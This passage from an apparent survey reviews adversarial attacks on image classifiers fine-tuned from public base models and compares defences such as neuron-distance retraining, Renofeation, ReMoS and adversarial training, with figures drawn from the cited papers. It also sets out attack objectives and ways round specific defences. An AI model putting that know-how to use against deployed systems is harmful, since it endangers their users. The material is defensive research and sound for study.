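Lei and colleagues give the same explanation as the 2018 work, that the base model's weights were already close to their final values and changed very little, but they don't report how far the weights moved. Their choice of task made large changes unlikely, since nine of STL10's ten classes nearly match classes in CIFAR-10. They also left out four of the ten base models they had attacked with frozen layers, including the three where the attack had worked least well for this task. The results show that a targeted attack can survive full fine-tuning on a closely related task, but not how it would fare on a distant one.

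### Attacks designed to survive fine-tuning

The attacks described so far work on a fine-tuned model only if its deep layers have stayed close to the base model's. Later researchers looked for something that fine-tuning would not change. *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations* (Ban and Dong, 2022) compared the weights of three base models before and after fine-tuning and found that the earlier a layer is, the less it changes. Early layers detect edges and textures, which are useful in almost any set of images, so training on a new task changes them little.

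Their attack therefore aims at the first layer. It produces a single pattern δ that the attacker can add to any image, and looks for the pattern that makes the first layer respond as strongly as possible:

maximise the average of ‖T₁(x + δ)‖² over the training images x, with no pixel of δ larger than 0.05

Pixel values run from 0 to 1 here, so the limit is about 13/255. The pattern raises the first layer's outputs so much that they obscure the useful information in the image. Ban and Dong show this with a photograph of a car. The fine-tuned model's features normally highlight parts such as the tyres and lamps, but adding the pattern raises nearly all the outputs together, which hides those parts.

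Ban and Dong added two versions of the attack. One also raises the outputs of the second layer. The other also trains the pattern on random noise of varying brightness and contrast, so that the pattern doesn't depend too much on how the base model's training images look.

This attack works best at early layers, where feature matching hardly works, because it doesn't have to match anything. To imitate a target at the first layer, an attacker would have to reproduce the target's edges, but any strong enough disturbance can ruin the features that later layers need. The attack is untargeted because the attacker can't control which answer the model gives.

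Ban and Dong tested the patterns on models fine-tuned for ten tasks. The version trained partly on noise caused average error rates of 72.20% and 77.80% on models made from two ResNets, and 95.30% on those made from a vision transformer. The best existing attack on each base model averaged 59.34%, 69.28% and 77.69%, in the same order. These rates cover whole test sets, so they include mistakes the models would have made without the attack. They also varied widely between tasks. On models made from the larger ResNet, the error rate was 94.99% for breeds of pet but only 11.40% for photographs of house numbers.

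An attack's strength on the base model was a poor predictor of its strength after fine-tuning. A standard universal pattern, built to change the larger ResNet's classifications, fooled it on 88.14% of images from its original task but caused an average error rate of only 43.86% on the models fine-tuned from it. The simplest version of Ban and Dong's attack fooled the base model on only 37.44% of images but caused an error rate of about 67% after fine-tuning. A developer who tests a defence with whatever attack works best on the base model can therefore badly underestimate the danger.

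Their explanation of why the patterns carry over is less convincing. They measured the similarity between gradients for different images, reasoning that if all images push the pattern in the same direction, images from a new dataset will too. The similarity was 0.61 for their attack (1 would mean identical directions) and close to zero for most others, and they report that attacks with higher similarity succeed more often after fine-tuning. But the method with the lowest similarity of the eight they compared, 0.0008, had the second-highest success, so the evidence for this correlation comes almost entirely from their own attack.

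After five passes through the STL10 data, one fine-tuned model had 95.38% clean accuracy and 55.02% accuracy on images with the pattern. After nineteen passes, its clean accuracy was 1.63 points higher, but its accuracy under attack had dropped to 28.96%. By these figures, stopping after five passes would result in fewer errors overall if attackers altered more than about 6% of the inputs.

This conflicts with the idea that more fine-tuning gives more protection. Longer training should make feature matching harder by increasing the drift in deep layers. But it doesn't seem to protect the early layers, and it may make the later ones depend more on details that the pattern hides.

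### Pushing an image far enough

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* that fine-tuning moves class boundaries, so an altered image that lies just outside its true class in the base model can end up back inside it. Their attack therefore pushes the image's features far enough from their original position that the image stays misclassified after a modest shift of the boundary.

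Their method, AdvEncoder, trains a small network to turn a fixed piece of random noise into one pattern for all images. The training loss has three parts. The first pushes the altered image's features away from those of the original, the second keeps the change small, and the third rewards changes to the image's high-frequency components, which carry its fine texture. Zhou and colleagues added the third part because shifting the features alone may leave the image in its original class. Image classifiers rely heavily on texture, so changing it is more likely to move the image towards a different class, even though the attacker has no labels.

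The method can also produce a patch that covers 3% of the image. The patch is clearly visible, but it would be easier to use in the physical world. Zhou and colleagues attacked 28 small base models, made with 14 training methods on two datasets. Averaged over the tasks they tried, the attack's success rate ranged from 61% to 88% for the pattern, which could change each pixel by at most 10/255, and from 78% to 95% for the patch.

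They then tested two changes that a developer might make to the base model. They fully fine-tuned it on each of four datasets, and in a separate test they pruned it, removing between 10% and 70% of its weights. They report that the attack remained highly effective in both tests, but they show the results only in graphs, and they ran the full fine-tuning on base models made with just one of the 14 methods. This is weaker support than Ban and Dong's results on ten fine-tuned tasks.

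Zhou and colleagues also compared the two attacks on STL10, using six base models. AdvEncoder's pattern succeeded between 53% and 62% of the time, while the noise-trained version of Ban and Dong's attack succeeded between 31% and 54% of the time. The attacker's images came from CIFAR-10, but Ban and Dong designed their method for an attacker who has the base model's own training images. The comparison is fair for an attacker who lacks those images, but it doesn't show which method better survives full fine-tuning.

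### How much the attacker must know about the tuning

An attacker may also try to imitate the developer by fine-tuning the same base model and attacking the copy. Arakelyan and colleagues used their 352 models to measure how much such an attacker needs to know. They had fine-tuned each base model on four datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and sets of pets and flowers), either fully or by training only the new classifier, with a classifier of either one layer or three. They then attacked each model through the others made from the same base, which gave about 20,000 comparisons.

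Attacks weakened most when the attacker didn't know whether the developer had trained the whole model or only the classifier. Not knowing the training dataset mattered less, and not knowing the number of classifier layers mattered least. Attacks built on a copy worked almost as well as attacks with full access to the target if the developer had trained only the classifier. They were much weaker if the developer had trained every layer, and knowing more about the training then hardly helped the attacker.

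The results of an attack through the base model alone weaken this otherwise good evidence that full fine-tuning protects. Arakelyan and colleagues report that their attack, which turns an image's feature vector away from its original direction, was highly effective however the developer had tuned the model. It beat almost all the attacks through copies, and on average it changed the target's output probabilities more than an attack with full access did.

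The base model is a better stand-in for the target than another fine-tuned model, possibly because two developers who fully fine-tune the same base model move away from it in different directions. If the two changes are equally large and unrelated, the fine-tuned models are about 1.4 times as far from each other as either is from the base. An attack built on another fine-tuned model also pushes the image across the boundaries of that model's own classifier, which the target doesn't share.

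Arakelyan and colleagues then compared two attackers more directly, using models made from one ResNet-50. One knew the whole training recipe except the batch size (the number of images per training step) and attacked a copy made with that recipe. The other knew only the base model, and did at least as well on average. A developer who names the base model but keeps the rest of the recipe secret is therefore probably hiding the part that is less useful to an attacker.

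The success rates themselves are harder to interpret, because Arakelyan and colleagues count every wrong answer on an altered image as a success, even if the model would have got the unaltered image wrong too. Averaged for each base model, the rates range from 48% to 90% on CIFAR-10, 64% to 99% on CIFAR-100, 25% to 50% on flowers and 44% to 50% on pets. Some of the highest are for base models trained by an early method, colouring in black-and-white pictures, and models built on them may make many mistakes even on unaltered images. The counting method affects the comparisons between kinds of knowledge less, because the targets are the same in each.

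### When full fine-tuning protects

The strongest evidence for full fine-tuning is still the 2018 flower model, where it almost completely stopped targeted feature matching. That model's task was very different from its base model's, it had several thousand training images, and its accuracy was more than double that of last-layer transfer, so its features must have changed a great deal. Under these conditions, an attacker with only the base model will probably struggle to produce a chosen wrong answer by matching features. Full fine-tuning gives little of this protection when the training run is short and the learning rate low, or when the base model can already do the task.

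There is little good evidence that full fine-tuning protects against an attacker who accepts any wrong answer, even under good conditions. The 37.25% on the flower model came from an attack that tries to imitate a target image, and attacks that only disturb early layers or push features away were not yet available. Full fine-tuning can also seem more protective than it is if the developer tests it only with attacks made using another fine-tuned copy, which it weakens most.

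Developers of larger models often don't fine-tune every layer. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024), which studies attacks on vision transformers, notes that full fine-tuning takes a lot of computing and storage as base models grow, and that methods which freeze the base model's weights and train small added modules can reach comparable accuracy. If those modules sit between the frozen layers, the later layers receive altered inputs, so their features differ from the base model's even though their weights are the same. How much this protects the model depends on how far the features drift, as with full fine-tuning.

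A developer has both models, so can measure this directly. The useful test is to run the same images through both models, measure how much the change in features varies from image to image, and then use the base model to build targeted and untargeted attacks at every layer and try them on the fine-tuned model. Counting the unfrozen layers is much easier but can be misleading, since the ants-and-bees model would have passed that check with every layer unfrozen.

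## Retraining a fine-tuned model away from its base

Ordinary fine-tuning changes a model's features only as much as the new task requires, which may be very little. In 2018 Wang and colleagues tried to force a larger change. They unfroze every layer of a fine-tuned model and trained it again on the same data, while requiring its features to differ from the base model's by a set amount. Later researchers pursued the same aim by starting from random weights, or by erasing the parts of the base model that the new task doesn't need.

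### The neuron-distance defence

As before, T(x) and S(x) are an image's features in the base model and in the fine-tuned model, here at the last frozen layer, K. The retraining solves

minimise the classification loss

subject to Σ ‖ |W| ∘ (T(x) − S(x)) ‖ > D

The sum runs over all training images, and D is a threshold that the developer chooses. The symbol ∘ means the two vectors are multiplied entry by entry. |W| has one entry for each neuron in layer K, which is the sum of the absolute values of the weights connecting that neuron to the next layer.

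These weights give more importance to changes in neurons that strongly affect the next layer. Without them, the model could reach the threshold by changing neurons that have little effect on it, and the attack would work as before. For convolutional layers, Wang and colleagues weight all neurons equally. As in their attack, they turn the constraint into a penalty, which applies whenever the distance is below D.

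Raising D makes the attack less effective but also rules out more of the solutions that classify well, so clean accuracy eventually falls. Wang and colleagues suggest raising it step by step for as long as accuracy stays acceptable. A good value for one model is a poor guide to the right value for another, because the sum depends on the number of training images and the size of the features. They tested values up to about 30,000 for faces and 10,000 for irises.

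The constraint would also allow a shift that is the same for every image, which does nothing to stop feature matching. The next layer could cancel such a shift by adjusting its biases, so the distance could be arbitrarily large without protecting the model. Retraining evidently did more than this in the 2018 experiments, because targeted attacks succeeded much less often. But a developer can't use the distance alone to measure protection.

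### What it achieved on faces and irises

| | Faces, before | Faces, after | Irises, before | Irises, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 98.55% | 95.69% | 88.27% | 91.0% |
| Targeted success | 92.6% | 30.87% | 95.9% | 12.6% |
| Untargeted success | 100% | 91.45% | 100% | 94.83% |

(Wang and colleagues give the iris model's original targeted success as 95.9% in one place and 100% in another. The difference hardly matters beside the fall to 12.6%.)

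Retraining cut the success rate of targeted attacks by two thirds on faces and by more on irises, but it barely reduced the success of untargeted attacks, in which any wrong label counts. On faces, the model correctly labeled 8.55% of the images in the untargeted attack, up from zero before retraining. Retraining moves an altered image's features away from the target's but not back to those of the true class, so the model probably still identifies most of the people in these images as someone else.

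The break-even formula shows how poor the exchange is on faces when every mistake counts equally. Clean accuracy falls from 0.9855 to 0.9569 and untargeted success from 1 to 0.9145, so

p = 0.0286 / (0.0286 + 0.9855 × 0.0855) = 0.0286 / 0.1129 ≈ 25.3%

At that share of attacks, both models would be right on 73.6% of all inputs. Few systems can expect one input in four to be an attack. But if a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the two models would do equal harm when about 3.3% of inputs are attacks.

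Using the targeted rates instead of the untargeted ones gives 4.5%. This figure is right only where an attacker gains nothing from being mistaken for a third person. That might be true of a login screen where the user first claims an identity, but not of a door that opens for anyone on a list.

The iris model has no break-even share, because its clean accuracy rose by almost three points. Wang and colleagues think the retraining found a better solution than the original training. They don't separate the effect of the extra training from that of the distance requirement, so the gain may have little to do with the defence. The starting point also seems to matter. When they unfroze every layer from the outset, they got only 75.85% on faces and 81.72% on irises, far below what they got by retraining a working model. A developer who wants to change every layer should probably train the new classifier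 first.

They report results for traffic signs similar to those for faces, though only in a graph. They also attacked the retrained face model at earlier layers, with less success than at the last layer, so the retraining had apparently changed the features throughout the network.

Training the face model normally takes several minutes, but the retraining that produced the figures above took two hours. The developer needs to do this only once per model, or once per threshold if several need trying, and it doesn't add to the computation needed for each prediction.

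### Hiding which base model was used

The retraining also defeats the test for identifying a model's base, which uses a fingerprint image whose features in the right base model are close to zero. Wang and colleagues made ten such images for each candidate and averaged the Gini coefficients of the fine-tuned model's scores. An average near zero would point to the right base.

Ordinary photographs gave coefficients between 0.648 and 0.999, while the classifier's biases alone gave coefficients below 0.011, so the proposed dividing line was 0.1. The test also distinguished two releases of InceptionV3 that had the same architecture but different weights, with coefficients below 0.075 for the right release and above 0.751 for the wrong one.

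In a retrained model, the features of a fingerprint image are T(x) plus the drift. T(x) is close to zero but the drift isn't, so multiplying the drift by the classifier's weights spreads the scores out again. When the candidate was the correct base model, the average coefficient was above 0.9846 for both the face and iris models, similar to the result for an ordinary photograph.

This hides the base model from one test, but an attacker could use the attack itself as another. Images built on the right base model still passed for the chosen person 30.87% of the time. An attacker could build ten targeted images on each candidate base model and check whether the fine-tuned model gives any of them its intended label. If the attempts are independent, at least one will succeed about 97.5% of the time with the right candidate. A wrong candidate should rarely succeed, since targeted examples seldom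 transfer between unrelated networks.

That would take more than the one query that Wang and colleagues allow their attacker, but it needs only the winning label. *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (2021) describes another test that needs only that label, which sends the model pairs of images prepared for each candidate base model. Its basic version assumes that the developer copied layers unchanged, so retraining should weaken it too.

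### Whether an attacker can copy the retraining

An attacker needs only a model similar enough to the retrained one for adversarial examples to transfer from it. Wang and colleagues reasonably argue that attackers can't reproduce the retrained model exactly because they lack the developer's training data, but this doesn't justify their claim that the defence has no clear countermeasure. For the face model, the attacker could photograph other people, build a last-layer model from the same base and apply the published retraining to it. The attacker could then match features in this surrogate, or in several surrogates with different thresholds at once.

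How well this would work depends on whether two retrainings push the features in similar directions. The constraint sets a distance but not a direction. When retraining begins, the two models' features are identical, so the first steps must come from the classification loss, which depends on the developer's own images and classes. A surrogate trained on images of other people may therefore move in a different direction. The results of Arakelyan and colleagues are consistent with this, since fully fine-tuned copies were worse surrogates for a target than the base model was.

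However, *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that adversarial examples transfer much better from adversarially trained surrogates, so an attacker can improve a poor surrogate this way. Later sections cover a 2019 re-test of the neuron-distance defence and measurements of attacks through surrogates.

The 2018 figures don't show how well retraining works against an attacker who knows about it, because Wang and colleagues tested the retrained models only with the original attack, which ignores the defence. The 30.87% is therefore a lower bound on what an informed attacker could achieve. An attacker who will accept any wrong answer has little need to adapt, since the original attack already succeeds 91.45% of the time.

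### Starting from random weights

Chin, Zhang and Marculescu (2020), in *Renofeation*, went further and discarded the base model's weights altogether. They first wanted to know whether full fine-tuning protects against an attack designed for last-layer transfer. They adapted the attack by Rezaei and Liu that drives one neuron to an extreme value, so that it works on an ordinary photograph x with a limited change δ:

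minimise ‖T(x + δ) − t‖² with no pixel of δ larger than 0.4

Here T gives the base model's features just below its classifier, and t is a vector with 1,000 in its first position and zeros elsewhere. The attack is untargeted, and Chin and colleagues count only images that the model classified correctly before they were altered. The limit is very large for pixel values that run from 0 to 1 (most of the attacks described so far used between 0.03 and 0.06). However, models trained without using the base model still classified at least 93% of the altered images correctly, so the images evidently remained recognisable.

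The table gives clean accuracy followed by attack success, in per cent, for a ResNet-18 on five tasks.

| Training | Dogs | Birds | Human actions | Indoor scenes | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer transfer | 84.22 / 96.06 | 67.02 / 96.47 | 73.64 / 92.49 | 72.54 / 88.95 | 88.52 / 86.40 |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.84 / 89.36 | 77.67 / 50.33 | 77.19 / 73.75 | 75.37 / 54.75 | 95.71 / 14.07 |
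| Random weights, no transfer | 70.77 / 5.99 | 69.76 / 6.14 | 51.90 / 5.82 | 59.93 / 6.73 | 87.38 / 3.00 |
| Renofeation | 78.11 / 9.83 | 79.03 / 3.41 | 79.07 / 7.16 | 76.79 / 11.08 | 95.59 / 2.86 |

The attack fooled fully fine-tuned models between 14% and 89% of the time. It worked best on the dog task, whose images all come from ImageNet, which the base model was trained on. This fits the earlier evidence that full fine-tuning protects least when the base model can already do the task. Chin and colleagues also found that, across tasks and training methods, the attack succeeded less often when the fine-tuned model was further from its base, whether they measured the distance in weights or in features.

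Training from random weights almost stopped the attack but lowered accuracy by up to 25 points compared with full fine-tuning. Renofeation, short for "re-training with noisy feature distillation", recovers nearly all of that accuracy. It also starts from random weights, but adds a term to the classification loss to penalise differences between the new model's features and the base model's on the training images.

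Two sources of noise keep the imitation from becoming too exact. The method randomly drops 10% of the feature channels that the new model must match, but only during training. It also averages the weights from many points late in training, saving a copy every 500 steps over 30,000 steps.

Pulling the features towards the base model's can protect the fine-tuned model, even though Wang and colleagues pushed them apart. According to Chin and colleagues, the extra term makes the two models agree only on the training images, and a small dataset leaves them free to differ elsewhere. The drift is therefore small for ordinary photographs but can be large for altered ones, and the attack works only if both drift alike. A change to the image that exploits the base model's exact weights may also do little to a network with different weights, in which case the features never move far from the true class.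 That would explain why this method stops an untargeted attack when neuron-distance retraining doesn't.

Results for the separate parts support this. DELTA, which fine-tunes from the base model's weights with the same feature-matching term, had an average attack success rate of 74.27% over the five tasks. Starting from random weights instead reduced the rate to 31.76%, with little change in clean accuracy. Adding dropout then lowered it to 14.17%, adding weight averaging instead lowered it to 11.96%, and adding both lowered it to 6.87%. Each addition left the new model's features farther from the base model's than the feature-matching term alone did.

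Renofeation was 3.73 points less accurate than plain full fine-tuning on dogs and 0.12 points less accurate on flowers, but more accurate on the other three tasks. On dogs, it makes up for the lost accuracy if about 5.4% of inputs are attacks. That share is low even though it is based on the success rate of untargeted attacks, which neuron-distance retraining hardly reduced. Compared with DELTA, the most accurate of the ordinary methods, Renofeation lost 6.28 points on dogs with ResNet-18 and about 8 with two of the three other networks Chin and colleagues tried. They suspect that a small set of dog photographs can't recover everything the base model had learned about dogs from ImageNet.

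With only a third of the training images, Renofeation reached 61.75% accuracy on birds (about ten images per class), compared with 63.41% for DELTA and 26.10% for training without transfer. Attack success stayed below 16% on all five tasks. This is encouraging for developers with little data, who have the most trouble protecting their models by unfreezing layers. The method needs much more computing than ordinary fine-tuning, since Chin and colleagues trained from random weights for 90,000 steps and fine-tuned for 30,000.

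The evidence is limited because Chin and colleagues used only one untargeted attack, built on the base model alone. They didn't test feature matching or an attacker who trains their own Renofeation model. That model would start from different random weights but imitate the same base model, so it might share more with the target than an unrelated network does. Random initial weights can remove the advantage an attacker gets from copied layers, but not the ordinary risk that attacks transfer between unrelated networks.

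### Keeping only the weights that the task needs

Training from random weights loses the speed that makes transfer learning attractive. In *ReMoS*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) tried to keep most of that speed by reusing only part of the base model. They reasoned that a base model serves many tasks, so it contains many weights that a particular fine-tuned model doesn't need but an attacker might exploit.

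ReMoS, for "relevant model slicing", first runs the new task's training images through the base model and counts how often each neuron's output exceeds a threshold. Each weight connects two neurons, and its coverage is the sum of their counts. The method then ranks all the weights twice, by coverage and by absolute size, from lowest to highest, and gives each weight the score

score = rank by coverage − rank by size

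The method scores each weight by subtracting its size rank from its coverage rank, both counted from the lowest. It keeps the weights with the highest scores, sets the rest to zero, and fine-tunes the whole model as usual. In a network with 1,000 weights, a weight ranked 900th for coverage and 200th for size would score 700 and probably stay. One ranked 900th for coverage and 950th for size would score −50 and might be set to zero, even though the new task uses it just as often. Zhang and colleagues penalise size because large weights carry more of the base model's general knowledge, including whatever makes it vulnerable. They rely on fine-tuning to restore any useful knowledge that the method erases.

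They tested ReMoS on two ResNets with the same five tasks and essentially the same attack as Chin and colleagues. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it reduced the rate of wrong answers on attacked images by 75% on ResNet-18 and 78% on ResNet-50, and lowered clean accuracy by less than 2%. Against attacks that try to activate many neurons throughout the network, the reduction was 63%. All these figures count any wrong answer, so they don't measure how often targeted attacks succeed.

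The method also works on language models, though less well. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, two early language models, to classify text, and attacked them by swapping words. ReMoS cut the error rate on attacked texts by 40% on average. In the best case, for RoBERTa on a question-answering dataset, the error rate fell from 74.02% to 36.36%, while clean accuracy fell from 90.25% to 89.60%. An error rate of a third or more under attack is still a serious problem for most uses.

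The method takes little extra time. Counting the active neurons takes a few minutes and choosing the weights takes at most about three more, and training then converges almost as fast as ordinary fine-tuning. In their comparison, Renofeation was less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning, and worse on ResNet-50 than on the smaller ResNet-18. But they trained every method for 30,000 steps, a third as many as Chin and colleagues, who got higher accuracy from ResNet-50 than from ResNet-18 on all five tasks. Renofeation was probably undertrained in this comparison, so the results are fair evidence that it is slow but only weak evidence that it is inaccurate.

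ReMoS may be easier for an informed attacker to imitate. The choice of which weights to erase depends only on the public base model, the new task's images and a few settings, with no randomness. Someone with similar images could therefore erase nearly the same weights and attack the resulting model. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the type of task, but they didn't test this attack because they built theirs on the original base model.

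*Reusing Deep Neural Network Models through Model Re-engineering* (2023) follows the same idea but uses gradient descent to search for the relevant weights. Its method, SeaM, removes the other weights before the developer reuses the model.

### Newer defences

Work on language models has revived the idea of moving a model's internal features away from those of its public base. *One Leak Away* proposes transforming the base model before fine-tuning so that it gives the same output for every input but represents the input differently internally.

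For image models, Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, combine retrained public models with one that the attacker has never seen. Their system, ZePAD, fine-tunes two public base models, which learned by different methods, on adversarial examples. The developer trains a third network only on clean local images. Each network has its own classifier, and ZePAD uses the classifiers' confidence to decide between them. The third network should be more confident on ordinary images, and the other two on altered ones.

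ZePAD is designed to stop untargeted attacks without lowering clean accuracy, and its paper reports almost no loss. With base models trained on CIFAR-10, average accuracy rose from 93.34% to 93.57% on the same dataset and fell from 82.63% to 82.51% on STL10. On traffic signs it rose from 79.18% to 94.51%, but much of that gain probably comes from training a network on the traffic signs themselves. The 2018 experiments showed a similar jump on this dataset when the developer unfroze some layers without adding a defence.

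The reported gains in accuracy on attacked images exceed 73% in the best cases. These gains depend on the confidence scores still separating altered images from ordinary ones, so the natural adaptive attack is to look for alterations that the clean-trained network misclassifies with high confidence. The attacker doesn't have that network's weights, but could train a surrogate for it on similar images, as with the retrained face model.

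## Adversarial training and which layers need it

Moving a fine-tuned model's features away from the base model's works only while an attacker can't guess the new features. Adversarial training doesn't depend on this secrecy. The developer alters training images so that the model misclassifies them, then trains the model to label them correctly. When this succeeds, the model assigns an altered image to its true class, not just to a class other than the attacker's target, so untargeted attacks should fail as well as targeted ones.

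Adversarial training requires more computing and reduces accuracy on clean inputs. Some researchers have tried to limit these drawbacks by hardening only certain layers, and others by hardening the model only against attacks that someone with the base model would make.

### The min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training data small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even when an attacker has altered every input as harmfully as the perturbation budget ε allows:

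minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with a gradient attack of perhaps seven or ten steps. They repeat the attack after each weight update, because images that fooled the old weights may not fool the new ones. In *TransferBreaker*, a study of speech recognition, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) found that one model took 0.42 hours per pass through the data with ordinary fine-tuning and 2.91 hours with adversarial fine-tuning, about seven times as long.

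For a small budget, the loss rises roughly in a straight line as the input changes, which gives

maximum loss ≈ L(f_θ(x), y) + ε · ‖∇ₓL‖

The last term measures how sensitive the loss is to the input. If the budget limits the change to each pixel, this term is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient over all pixels. Adversarial training therefore penalises sensitivity in every direction. The usual explanation for the loss of clean accuracy is that the model has to stop relying on some patterns that help it classify ordinary images, because they are faint enough for an attacker to erase or fake.

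A model is robust to a given budget if no change to the input within that budget alters the model's answer. In practice, researchers report robust accuracy, the model's accuracy on images that a particular attack has altered.

### Where robustness arises in the network

In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Siddiqui and Breuel (2021) trained different parts of a network in different ways to find out which parts make it robust. They split two VGG and two ResNet models into six modules each. After training a whole network on ordinary images, they reset some modules to random weights and retrained them on adversarial examples, with the rest frozen. They also did the reverse, retraining some modules of an adversarially trained network on ordinary images. They measured robustness with a 200-step gradient attack that had full access to the weights.

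On CIFAR-10, the networks were robust to changes of up to 8/255 per pixel only if their early layers had been adversarially trained, either at the start or during retraining. Adversarially retraining only the late layers of a normally trained network didn't make it robust. When a robust network's first two modules were retrained on ordinary images, the whole network lost its robustness, but its clean accuracy hardly changed.

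Siddiqui and Breuel then repeated the test layer by layer on ResNet-18. The first layer contributed the most, and the benefit of adding more levelled off after the seventh. They also tried every combination of modules, in case mixing early and late ones worked better than a simple cut between them, and found that the early modules always mattered.

The result is less clear-cut on larger images. For the full ImageNet dataset, Siddiqui and Breuel tested only ResNet-50 and trained it with a one-step attack, which needs less compute. Leaving the first two modules out of adversarial training again gave poor robustness, but the next three, which are all the remaining modules except the classifier, also played a large part. So early layers seem to be necessary in general, but close to sufficient only for small images. Siddiqui and Breuel suggest that larger objects need layers that take in more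 of the picture, and that the early modules of a big network hold too few of its weights to provide robustness alone.

They offer an explanation based on the features. They projected feature vectors from ordinary and altered images, taken at four depths of a ResNet-50, onto two dimensions. The two groups already differed after the first block and hardly overlapped after the fourth. On this account, an altered image of a cat produces features that no ordinary image has, rather than the features of a dog. This starts in the early layers, and the later layers can't classify these features consistently.

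That can't be true of every attack. Siddiqui and Breuel used attacks that only raise the model's loss, while a feature-matching attack gives the altered image the features of a genuine image from another class. Altered and genuine images should therefore overlap far more at the layer it targets. Siddiqui and Breuel's account fits feature matching less well than it fits attacks that disturb early layers or push features away from their starting point.

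### Hardening only the new classifier

For developers who use last-layer transfer, adversarial training would take the least computation if they applied it only to the classifier. But no classifier can distinguish an altered image from a genuine one with the same features, so this can help only with altered images whose features still differ from those of genuine images in other classes.

In *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) froze public base models and adversarially trained the classifier to recognize traffic signs. They then attacked the result with AdvEncoder and with Ban and Dong's first-layer patterns, both built using only the base model. The adversarial training gave little protection, as one would expect from the layer experiments. The attacks still succeeded more than half the time on average, and clean accuracy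 fell noticeably.

### Inheriting robustness from a robust base model

If the base model's maker trained it adversarially, the frozen layers stay robust, and the developer can train the classifier on ordinary images. *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (Nern, Georgi and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier experiments in which robust features led to robust classifiers and fragile features to fragile ones, and gives a proof for linear classifiers.

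The proof uses the same ratio, m/‖w‖, that limited how much mismatch a feature-matching attack could tolerate. Here m is the lead of the model's chosen class over a rival on an ordinary image. An attack that moves the features by a vector v can reduce this lead by at most ‖w‖‖v‖, so the chosen class stays ahead if

‖v‖ < m / ‖w‖

If this holds for every rival class and every change within the budget, no attack within the budget can alter the answer. For example, if the lead is 6 and the weight difference has length 2, the features can move up to 3 units without changing the answer. If no permitted change moves the base model's features more than 2.5 units, the image is safe from these attacks.

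A wide margin on the source image helps the defender here because the attacker has to move the features farther to leave the true class, whereas in feature matching a wide margin on the target image helped the attacker.

The proof assumes that the classifier is a single linear layer and that its input features are exactly those whose movement the developer has measured. It also requires knowing the largest movement that any permitted change could cause. Nern and colleagues estimate this by attacking the features, but a better attack might find a larger movement, so in practice the developer gets evidence rather than a guarantee. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In their tests, every image that met it kept its label under attack, as did some that didn't.

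Nern and colleagues also bound the average damage to a whole dataset:

average loss under attack − average clean loss ≤ C · L(W) · A

A, the adversarial sensitivity score, is the average of the largest feature movement for each image. C limits how fast the loss can change with the class scores. For the usual classification loss, C equals 2 and L(W) is the length of the longest weight vector in the classifier. Extending the bound from one dataset to new images requires independent samples and a loss with an upper limit, and adds a term that shrinks as the dataset grows. Since A doesn't depend on labels, a developer could compute it for several candidate base models before training anything.

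The bound is loose. Across two robust base models and three new tasks, A was between 12 and 55 times the damage it limits, after allowing for C and L(W). The bound is more useful for comparing tasks. With a robust ImageNet model as the base, A was 2.75 for a set of photographs of scenes, 15.7 for CIFAR-10 and 53.2 for Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes). The attack raised the average loss by 0.14, 4.14 and 9.4 respectively. On the last two tasks, almost no test image met the condition for a safe answer, and accuracy dropped steeply under attack. Nern and colleagues attribute this to the difference between these small images and the photographs in ImageNet. Evidently, a base model's robustness can't be relied on to transfer to a task whose images look unlike the ones the model was trained on.

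The bound also gives a reason to keep the classifier's weights small. When Nern and colleagues penalised large weights, the longest weight vector for one of the CIFAR-10 models shrank from 4.4 to 2.1, and the rise in loss under attack fell from 0.74 to 0.46. This doesn't necessarily make the model more secure, because smaller weights can make it less confident in its wrong answers without reducing how many it gives. For example, halving every weight in a linear classifier halves both m and ‖w‖, so every prediction stays the same, as does the ratio that decides whether an image is safe.

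### How ordinary fine-tuning removes robustness

If the developer fine-tunes the layers of a robust base model, the guarantee no longer applies. As before, let T be the base model's features, S the fine-tuned model's, and d the drift between them. The movement that an attack causes in the fine-tuned model is

S(x + δ) − S(x) = [T(x + δ) − T(x)] + [d(x + δ) − d(x)]

The first bracket is small because the base model is robust. Ordinary fine-tuning does nothing to keep the second bracket small, because the training data contain no altered images. If the drift on an altered image differs much from the drift on the original, the model loses its robustness, and measuring clean accuracy does not reveal the loss.

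In the reverse experiments of Siddiqui and Breuel, retraining two modules on ordinary images was enough to remove the robustness, but those modules started from random weights. Normal fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and changes the early layers least, so it may remove robustness more slowly.

Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues tracked robustness during fine-tuning in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025). They started from a vision transformer pretrained on 14 million ordinary images and used no adversarial training at any stage. They fine-tuned it on five datasets with seven methods and attacked the models every 50 steps early in training. They trained 231 models, including some for a separate test on unfamiliar image styles. The attack had full access to each model but could change each pixel by at most 1/255, a very small amount.

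On Caltech256, a set of images of everyday objects in 256 classes, clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 steps for several of the methods. Robust accuracy climbed to about 25% around step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end of training. The researchers suggest that the model first learns to use the general features it already has, then gains its last few points of accuracy from fragile details of the new dataset. This fits Ban and Dong's finding that longer fine-tuning made a model more vulnerable to their patterns.

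To compare the methods, Li and colleagues plotted accuracy against robustness for every checkpoint and kept those that no other checkpoint beat on both. They then measured the area under the resulting curve, which would be 1 for a method that reached 100% on both. The table gives five of the seven methods. BitFit trains only the bias terms, LoRA adds small trainable changes to the attention layers, and Compacter inserts small trainable modules between frozen layers.

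| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech256 | Birds | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
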